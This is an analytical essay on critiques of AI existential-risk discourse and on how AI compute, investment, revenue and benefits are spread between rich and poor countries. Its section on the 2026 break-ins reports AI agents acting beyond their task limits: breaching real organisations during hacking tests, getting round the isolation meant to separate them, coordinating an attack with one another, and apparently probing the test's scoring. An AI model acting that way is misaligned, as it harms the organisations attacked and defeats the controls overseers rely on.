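Indermit Gill leaves the question of AI doom to rich countries because he thinks poor ones should focus on catching up. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues also think people talk about doom too much, but their concern is justice. In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), the five bioethicists argue that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly and from the people AI already harms.

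### The steps of the argument

The critics begin with the people who raise the alarm. Some run AI companies, which gives them a conflict of interest because they profit from the technology whose ethics they are debating. Others belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, or to its longtermist wing, which holds that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Both groups come mostly from rich Western countries. The critics cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the guidance, and African and South American countries for none.

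The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord argues that people yet to be born vastly outnumber the living, so we should not risk their future for the sake of the present. Jecker and colleagues reply that adding up welfare in this way is a characteristically Western approach to ethics. On their reading, under the African ethic of ubuntu people can favour the living to some degree, and it may be wrong to sacrifice one member of a community to help many. They add that if AI wipes out humanity, nobody has wronged the people who are never born as a result.

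That may be right, but extinction would also kill everyone alive, including everyone in Malawi. Most of the reasons that Abungu and colleagues give concern living people, and would hold even if longtermism were false. Jecker and colleagues seem to accept this, since they advise taking the existential risk from AI seriously "without assuming longtermism is the best response".

They give no probability of their own for an existential catastrophe from AI. They quote Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, two researchers of existential risk, who thought AI was not an ongoing or imminent danger but might be the main long-term one. They say that forecasters of AI catastrophe "cannot draw on empirical evidence", whereas astronomers can consult the record of asteroid strikes. They worry that a frightening story therefore gets more weight than it deserves. They assume that nuclear weapons, climate change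 and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats, and conclude that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about those. They also think AI is at least as likely to bring enormous benefits, such as rapid drug discovery, as existential catastrophe.

These claims don't fit together well. If nobody has the evidence to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can say that one is no more likely than a nuclear catastrophe or a medical revolution. A government could also resolve the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons. And not knowing the odds is a poor reason to relax when the possible loss is very large. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

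Jecker and colleagues still recommend addressing catastrophic risk, using a formula from hazard analysis in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and by vulnerability. A culture of safety in AI companies would reduce the hazard, designing safety in from the start would reduce exposure, and preparing for crises would reduce vulnerability. Preparing for crises is the only one of these measures that a government such as Malawi's has much power over.

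The last step in the argument is that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from biased algorithms, false information, threats to privacy, and the absence of people in countries like Mozambique from the data that AI systems learn from. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a shorter piece by the same authors, gives priority to ensuring that people living now can lead "minimally good lives", reducing global inequalities of wealth and power, and starting the ethical criticism of AI with the power of the big technology companies. The journal article ends more mildly, with a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. A donor who accepted only that conclusion could keep funding AI safety research.

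### Three different charges

The article combines several complaints that other critics also tend to group together. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of how people imagine AI's future in global health, lists three in a single sentence, though any one could be true without the others: that dramatic stories about AI are too speculative, that they hide political motives, and that they distract from current harms.

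Critics who call catastrophe talk speculative mean that catastrophe is unlikely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". A committee of Britain's House of Lords called such fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

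Some critics charge that talk of AI catastrophe serves the people who build AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's harms, has called it a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, observes that when longtermists let uncertain benefits to future people outweigh concrete harms to living ones, the result often suits the longtermists.

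Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, as a goal that needs no defence. They attribute this to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the movement to build AGI has kept much of the eugenicists' prejudice and uses the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

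An idea's origins don't make it false, and many people fear AGI without wanting to improve the human species. The point about testing, however, doesn't depend on that history. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone could accept it, and might also conclude that the remedy is not to build AGI. Gebru and Torres's argument is therefore a stronger criticism of the companies than of the belief that AGI would be dangerous.

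An AI executive might warn of catastrophe to impress investors or play down the danger to keep regulators away, so motive is a reason for caution about both claims. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which builds frontier AI, joined those warning that speculation about the future might crowd out current problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the same caution applies to him.

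The third charge is that attention is limited. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermists in particular can be expected to neglect the present, because if trillions of future lives are at stake, their number outweighs today's moral problems. On this view, even a disaster that killed huge numbers of people would matter little if humanity recovered. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources away from the global poor.

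Okolo (2023), in *AI in the Global South*, makes a different complaint from these critics, though she is sometimes grouped with them. She writes that discussion of AI's harms to health care, jobs and policing has centred on the West and left out how AI may affect developing countries. She does not mention existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly finds that neither visions of doom nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do to the Global South. If both are right, poor countries might gain nothing when a newspaper replaces an article on extinction with one on biased hiring software in Chicago. Okolo later co-wrote the 2025 Brookings paper that warned of extinction, which shows that one person can hold both concerns.

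### The reply that the two concerns can support each other

Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, answer Jecker and colleagues by proposing a "multigenerational bioethics" that gives weight to both present and future people and draws on several ethical traditions. They grant that extreme longtermism could permit neglecting or even harming large numbers of living people for the sake of future ones, and that many critics find this absurd. But someone can care about the far future without accepting that such neglect or harm is permissible.

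In *Caring for present and future generations alike* (2024), Syropoulos, Law and Young reanalysed an earlier study and ran five new ones, with 4,032 participants. People with strongly longtermist beliefs showed more moral concern than the general population for future generations, living people and groups other than their own. In *The case for longtermism* (2024), the same team surveyed 4,451 people about climate change. The roughly one quarter who endorsed longtermism were more supportive of climate justice for both future generations and disadvantaged groups alive today.

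This is evidence against the idea that caring about future people leaves less sympathy for people alive today. But both papers measured associations, and generous people may score highly on every question about concern for others. Crary also worries about what longtermists fund when they have to choose, which a survey of the public can't settle.

The two concerns could also meet in a more practical way. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Jecker and colleagues themselves give the example of false information, which can spread disease and weaken support for action on climate change. They also suggest that solidarity among people alive today would help the world respond to existential threats. In a commentary listed on PhilArchive, Bao and Zeng propose using the attention that existential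 risk attracts to interest people in the rest of AI ethics. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, although a shared cause would not settle how to divide a budget.

### Does it actually divert attention?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were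 and how much each would matter.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the diversion claim were true of these readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
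| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The drop of 0.42, which would support the diversion claim, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

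This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about biased algorithms. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers as serious, while a minister has limited time to divide between them. Reading five headlines is also unlike years of news coverage, and nobody in the experiments lived in a poor country. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, goes too far in concluding that the diversion claim "simply is not true".

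Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence about institutions mostly from the United States. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They conclude that the diversion claim is largely unsupported but concede that some trade-offs may exist.

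Talk of extinction could still divert attention from present harms even if concern about both has grown. If spending on present harms rose by a tenth, it might have risen by a fifth without that talk, and Swoboda and colleagues have no comparison that would show this. The claim of diversion is most plausible where the resource is clearly fixed, such as the agenda of a two-day summit or the time of a country's few AI specialists. Testing it for poor countries would require finding out what those specialists, or the diplomats and foundations that deal with such countries, stopped doing when they took up existential risk.

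### The break-ins of 2026

The charge that catastrophe talk is speculative has held up less well than the other two. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

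These cases were not yet known when Jecker and colleagues wrote that forecasters of AI catastrophe had no empirical evidence. Forecasters now have some evidence for one step on the path to catastrophe, namely that capable agents can take harmful actions outside the limits of their task and that the barriers around them can fail. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. This resembles the unintended goals that Abungu and colleagues warn about.

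The later links are still conjecture. Breaking into a company falls far short of killing billions of people, and these agents did not show they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. A few incidents in one year, in tests designed to measure hacking, also don't yield an annual probability of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million should probably raise it, but the break-ins aren't enough to determine a new estimate.

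Real attacks do even less to answer the charge about motives, because a company can regret a break-in and still benefit from the impression that its product is powerful. They may also compete with other news for attention more successfully than hypothetical attacks did. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment answered in 2024, when an AI agent attacking a company on its own initiative was still mostly hypothetical, and the results might be different today. If they were, readers would be giving more of their concern to a danger supported by better evidence, but a lender in Nairobi whose software wrongly refuses loans might still escape notice.

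## Where frontier AI's compute, investment and revenue are

Most of the people quoted so far, whatever they want done about frontier AI, assume step 1 of the argument, that the money ends up in a few rich places. For the companies that produce AI, we can check this by looking at where the compute is, where investors put their money and who collects the revenue. These are imperfect measures of gains, because a data centre only costs money until somebody pays to use it, investors may never get their money back, and revenue has to cover expenses before anyone makes a profit. They also leave out what users gain.

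### Compute by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China had 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, but the researchers think the split between countries is broadly right.

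Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a newer estimate based on customs records and chip production data. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. China got 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

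Customs records may miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. If the 10 percent figure left out all of them, China's true share would be about 15 percent, still far below the American share. An investor estimate, GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), puts the American share higher, at 93 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data.

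Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic use.

### Chips for training and chips for running models

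Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, looked at compute from the point of view of a customer. In October 2023 they went through the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to see where a developer could rent Nvidia's AI chips. Training a frontier model takes the most powerful chips, while older ones are often good enough to run a model that somebody has already trained. They sorted countries by the best chips on offer:

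| Group | Chips for rent | Countries | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute North | Good enough for training (Nvidia's A100 or H100) | 17 | United States, China, France, Japan, India |
| Compute South | Only the older V100, better suited to running models | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, United Arab Emirates, Malawi |

Lehdonvirta told Time that the names are only an analogy with the Global North and South. Taiwan is in the Compute South even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The paper places all low-income and lower-middle-income countries in the Desert, but its own table lists India, a lower-middle-income country, in the North. No other country in those two income groups had any of these chips for rent.

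The census counts locations, whether they have a few chips or many thousands. China had 27 locations with AI chips and the United States had 22, but none of China's offered the H100, then the most powerful chip. The count also excludes Google's own chips, companies' private clusters and government machines. Finland is therefore in the Desert despite having a public supercomputer with nearly 12,000 AI chips.

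The same team later repeated the exercise with nine cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found training hardware in 24 countries, and that in another nine they found only hardware for running models. South Africa was the only African country on the list, and Brazil the only South American one.

Developers in countries without data centres can still use AI. A programmer in Nairobi can rent computing power in Virginia, and the distance makes little difference for training a model. It matters more for applications that have to answer quickly, such as voice assistants. However, countries without data centres have less power over AI. A government could require an audit before anyone trained a model on its soil, but it would struggle to enforce the same rule abroad.

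### Owners and governments

Even a country that has AI data centres may not own them. According to The Decoder, 26 of the 132 locations with AI hardware in the later census were in the United States, but American companies ran 87, so at least 61 of those must be in other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This is close to the 72 percent that went to the United States, but the two figures measure different things, since the five companies also have chips abroad and other companies have chips in the United States. The companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the companies that build frontier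 models.

The country where a data centre stands and the home country of the company that runs it can both claim authority over it. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, for example, US law enforcement agencies can issue warrants for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States to see how far such claims might reach. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects by number and 48 percent by investment value.

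Chinese companies operate 5 percent by value, in countries including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. This is probably an underestimate because information on Chinese projects is scarce. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value, so the American share could be higher too. A ministry in Accra that wants to keep its records away from foreign governments may therefore gain less than it hopes from a local data centre if a foreign company runs it.

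### Investment

Over 80 percent of private AI investment in 2024 went to the G7 group of rich democracies, according to *AI risks making global inequality worse* (Kraus, 2025), written for the anti-poverty ONE Campaign. Another 6 percent went to China. Africa's 54 countries, home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, received 0.05 percent. Of more than 2,000 newly funded AI companies, nine were African, and four of those were in South Africa. Kraus takes the figures from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and does not give the dollar amounts.

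The label "G7" can mislead, because Italy and Canada are not doing as well as the United States. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Shimabukuro (2026) attributes the American figure to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures don't cover Africa, so its share may have changed since 2024, when it was about 0.05 percent.

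Private investment here means money that investors put into companies, so it leaves out much government money. Heffernan notes that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison with America. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI, according to Brookings.

It also leaves out what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres, which is now much more than private investment. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projects about $764 billion in capital spending in 2026 by the five American companies that own most of the compute, a little below the World Bank's projection. The projection for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together is about $102 billion. GSFM reports that in July Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, about twice the projection for those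 four Chinese companies combined. Capital spending also covers things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres are the main reason it has grown so fast.

A lot of this money goes abroad, because American companies import most of their equipment. Asia accounted for 65 percent of the world's exports of AI-related goods in 2025, with China at 18 percent and Taiwan at 12 percent, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Malaysia was among the ten largest exporters. The category is very broad, with total exports of $3.8 trillion, and much of it has nothing to do with frontier AI. Still, the income from building data centres seems to reach more countries than the income from owning them, including some that are not rich, though hardly any of them are in Africa.

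### Revenue

Most public figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue are annualised run rates, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI puts the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, gives $65 billion for Anthropic in July and $40 billion for OpenAI in August.

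Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion is its July revenue, about $5.4 billion, multiplied by twelve, so its revenue over the following year could be much higher or lower. OpenAI's figure may already be out of date. At the end of September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, and that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. These payments go from one American company to another. The article also cites an analysis of 34 leading AI start-ups, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 89 percent of the group's revenue.

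China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. Many people nevertheless use Chinese models. Evli reports that the Chinese share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later. Chinese developers charge less and often let people download their models for free, so revenue is a poor measure of how much people use a model and an even worse measure of how much they benefit from it.

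### Profit, wages and tax

The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. For now, the companies with the fastest-growing revenue therefore have little profit to share or tax. Their spending is income for others, including chipmakers, cloud companies and their own staff, who mostly live near the offices and pay income tax there. Shareholders can also get rich before there is any profit, if the company's valuation rises.

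Any profits will belong to the companies' shareholders. Tax on those profits will go mainly to the countries where the companies are based or report their profits, which may not be where their customers live. A ChatGPT subscriber in Lagos may get excellent value, and Nigeria may collect some sales tax. But an engineer who helped build the product pays income tax in California, and any profit goes to OpenAI's owners.

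Those owners can live outside the United States. Norway is in the Compute Desert, but its state oil fund owns shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, so Norwegians gain when those shares go up. Pension funds do the same for workers in other rich countries. A country can get part of the producers' gains this way without building anything if its people or government have savings to invest, but most people in Malawi have none. Not all Americans own shares either, so even in the United States much of the gain goes to a fairly small group.

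### Countries that do not fit "rich against poor"

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models in Epoch's database, according to Poleg. But China is an upper-middle-income country, much poorer per person than Germany or Japan, which account for very little of that compute. If step 1 means that the producers' gains go to rich countries in general, both China and most rich countries are exceptions.

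India has more AI compute than nearly any other poor country, but very little per person. It hosts training-grade chips, and its government offers start-ups and researchers subsidised use of a pool of about 18,000 processors, according to Brookings. By comparison, xAI's Colossus, an American supercomputer, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Even if every processor in the Indian pool were as powerful as an H100, the pool would make up only about 0.1 percent of the world's total compute, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

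The Gulf states are rich and have so far built little frontier AI, but they now offer energy and capital to attract developers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will own around 11 percent of the world's compute by 2031, compared with about 5 percent for Europe. The estimate depends on very large projects that may never open.

Producers' gains are concentrated, as stated in step 1, but most of them go to American companies and their shareholders, with China a distant second. Other rich countries are outsiders too, but they have much more money and diplomatic influence than Malawi. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a rich country without AI chips may be able to pay for its own computing centre, or use diplomacy to affect what happens in countries that have chips.

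## Whether AI's gains spread to poor countries

American companies collect most of the revenue from frontier AI, but a shopkeeper in Lagos may gain far more from using ChatGPT than OpenAI earns from her. Inventors usually keep only a small part of what a technology is worth to its users. Poor countries could therefore gain a lot from AI they don't build or own, provided that it reaches them and works there.

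### How gains travel and what blocks them

Free chatbots are the simplest way for AI's gains to reach poor countries, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one without a bank card. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* links the growth of the Chinese company DeepSeek in Africa to how easy its free chatbot is to get. DeepSeek also lets people download its models. Microsoft expects open models like these to lower barriers to AI, for instance where users need a particular language, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Prices for paying users are also falling quickly. By the World Bank's figures, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of nearly 300 in two years.

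Medicines and scientific knowledge can help people who never use a computer. If AI helps a laboratory in Boston find a better malaria drug, a child in Malawi can benefit without having electricity at home. But such benefits can arrive late. From 1996, combination drugs transformed HIV treatment in rich countries, at around $10,000 per patient a year. Most Africans who needed them had to wait until the next decade, when generic versions and foreign aid made them affordable.

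Using AI directly takes a connection, and Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* shows how much that varies:

| Income group | People with internet access | Fixed broadband, as a share of monthly income per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 93% | 1% |
| Upper-middle | 80% | 3% |
| Lower-middle | 52% | 8% |
| Low | 27% | 31% |

These figures are a few years old, and most people in poor countries go online by phone, which is cheaper than fixed broadband. People also need the skills to use a device. UNDP reports that in Asia and the Pacific, only about one in four people in cities and fewer than one in five in the countryside can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Women in South Asia are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. UNDP also cites the One Laptop per Child programme, which delivered computers to schools that often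 had no trained teachers, local material or reliable internet. As a result, many of the computers went unused.

Language is another barrier. Many African languages barely feature in the data that models learn from, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). The barrier can shrink quickly, though. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English on a broad test of knowledge, and that GPT-4o cut the difference to 9 points. The share of people in Japan who use AI then rose by about a third in under a year. But speakers of Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, lack the vast stock of digital text and the customers with money to spend that Japan has.

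### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool in a given period. Its own report runs to March 2026, and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
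| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap did widen in percentage points, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period. Someone in the North was about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as someone in the South at the start and about 1.78 times as likely at the end, so the relative gap barely changed.

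The averages also imply that only about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in Microsoft's Global North and that roughly two-thirds of AI users live in the South. A South that big must include China, so its average is a poor guide to AI use in Malawi. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that the North includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. These two lead the ranking for AI use, at 73.3 and 64.3 percent. The United States comes 21st, at 33 percent, even though it has most of the world's AI compute.

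Differences in internet access explain much of the gap. Microsoft estimates that 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South have internet access, so about 31 percent of internet users in the North use AI, against 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access, and new users there adopted AI at the same rate as people already online, a little under half the gap would close. The rest must come from factors such as skills, language, income and the kind of work people do. The fifteen countries where AI use has grown fastest since early 2025 include Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam and Kyrgyzstan, which are much poorer than Japan, but none of the fifteen is in Africa.

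Microsoft's measure is a rough one, based on data its own products send back and adjusted for its market share in each country. Forsal.pl notes that a single visit to any of 19 tools counts as use, and that official Chinese statistics put adoption in China far above Microsoft's 16.4 percent.

Anthropic compares each country's use of its chatbot, Claude, with the level expected from the country's working-age population. Its September 2025 report found that use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore, but 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. The report also found that, across countries, 1 percent higher income per person was associated with 0.7 percent higher use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

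In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not predict adoption among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If he is right, AI use in those countries could grow without incomes rising first. The result is less encouraging for the poorest countries, because the overall gap between rich and poor countries remains.

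People in rich and poor countries also use AI differently. Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but Anthropic (2026) finds that coursework makes up a larger share of use in the lowest-income countries than elsewhere. Microsoft likewise reports that people in the Global South use AI especially for learning. Many early users there are probably students. Learning with AI could benefit them a lot, but it would take years to raise their wages.

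### What field trials found

People can use AI every day without benefiting from it. Randomised trials, which give a tool to some people chosen at random and withhold it from others, are the best way to find out whether it helps.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave some of them a free GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, revenue and profit did not change. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse than similar owners without the adviser. One explanation the researchers offered is that the weaker owners asked about much harder problems. The worse results among struggling owners are a problem for the World Bank's hope that AI can stand in for scarce experts.

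A trial in Nairobi had a more even result. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who checked a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better, but most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover anyway, so a real benefit to a few could be hard to detect. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome.

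*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an AI tutor in Nigeria. Secondary school pupils in Benin City practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in a six-week after-school programme supervised by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils who were not offered a place, a large gain for such a short programme. Pupils at every level improved, but girls and those who had started with better marks gained most. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra classroom time with a teacher.

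The trials are strong evidence that AI built in California can be useful in Africa. They also show that for a tool to help, someone has to design it for the job and be on hand while people use it. The clinic tool was part of a clinician's routine and the tutor was used alongside a teacher, whereas the Kenyan shopkeepers had to judge the AI's advice alone.

Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, and everyone in these trials already had access to a phone, a clinic or a secondary school. A farmer in Chad may have none of these. But the trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Today's models are much stronger, so the results may understate what AI could now do for the people it reaches.

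### Forecasts of a wider gap

A poor country can fall behind in different ways. Suppose that without AI, income per person would rise over ten years from $1,000 to $1,400 in a poor country and from $50,000 to $58,000 in a rich one. If AI raises those final figures to $1,450 and $70,000, the poor country gains but the gap widens. If the poor country reaches only $1,200 with AI, its people are richer than when they started, but each has $200 less than they would have had without AI. If their income falls to $900, they are worse off than when they started. In the first case, the objection is to how the gains are shared. In the other two, AI harms the poor country even without any accident or misuse.

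UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* is named after the nineteenth-century divergence, when steam power and factories made some countries far richer than the rest. The report, which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, describes two gaps that could lead AI to do the same. One is in capability. China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore can already use AI, while Afghanistan, the Maldives and Myanmar lack the skills and reliable power, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *UN warns about AI becoming another 'Great Divergence'*. The other is in vulnerability. A country with a fragile grid might host data centres for foreign companies and suffer the environmental damage while earning little of the money.

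UNDP thinks this outcome can be avoided and that AI can help latecomers catch up. It wants governments to put people's skills first, and to share computing power, data and basic models with others in their region, since few countries can afford all of these alone. The report's evidence on capability is stronger than its evidence that poor countries will end up worse off than they would have been without AI.

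*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), an IMF paper, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. This is the first case in the example above, where every country gains but rich countries gain more. The estimate comes from a model of the world economy in which countries differ in how much of their output comes from industries that AI affects, how well prepared they are to use AI, and how easily they can get the technology and data. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference in growth, but probably not close it.

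More recent IMF figures fit the same pattern. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writes that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave world output about 5 percent larger. In the better of the IMF's two scenarios for sub-Saharan Africa, which assumes more reliable power and internet, the gain is only about 4 percent. The estimates rest on different assumptions, so the exact difference means little, but the region would apparently need much better power and internet just to come close to the average gain.

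### When cheap labour stops attracting investment

All of these forecasts assume that AI changes jobs gradually and leaves most people in work. The outlook is worse if, as Abungu and colleagues fear, machines take over the work that poor countries now do cheaply. Until now, companies built factories where wages were low, and people left farms to work in them and learned skills that attracted better factories. The Center for Global Development notes that poor countries have on the whole been catching up with rich ones since about 2000.

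Automation could end this. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $20 in Italy and $1 in Bangladesh, and an Italian company buys a machine that does the same work for $5 an hour. Bangladesh is still cheaper, but its advantage has shrunk from $19 to $4, and some buyers will pay an extra $4 for quick delivery. Once the machine costs 50 cents an hour, Bangladeshi workers can't win the order at any wage they could live on. A Bangladeshi factory could buy the same machine, but it would then compete on electricity, ports and interest rates, where poor countries are usually weaker.

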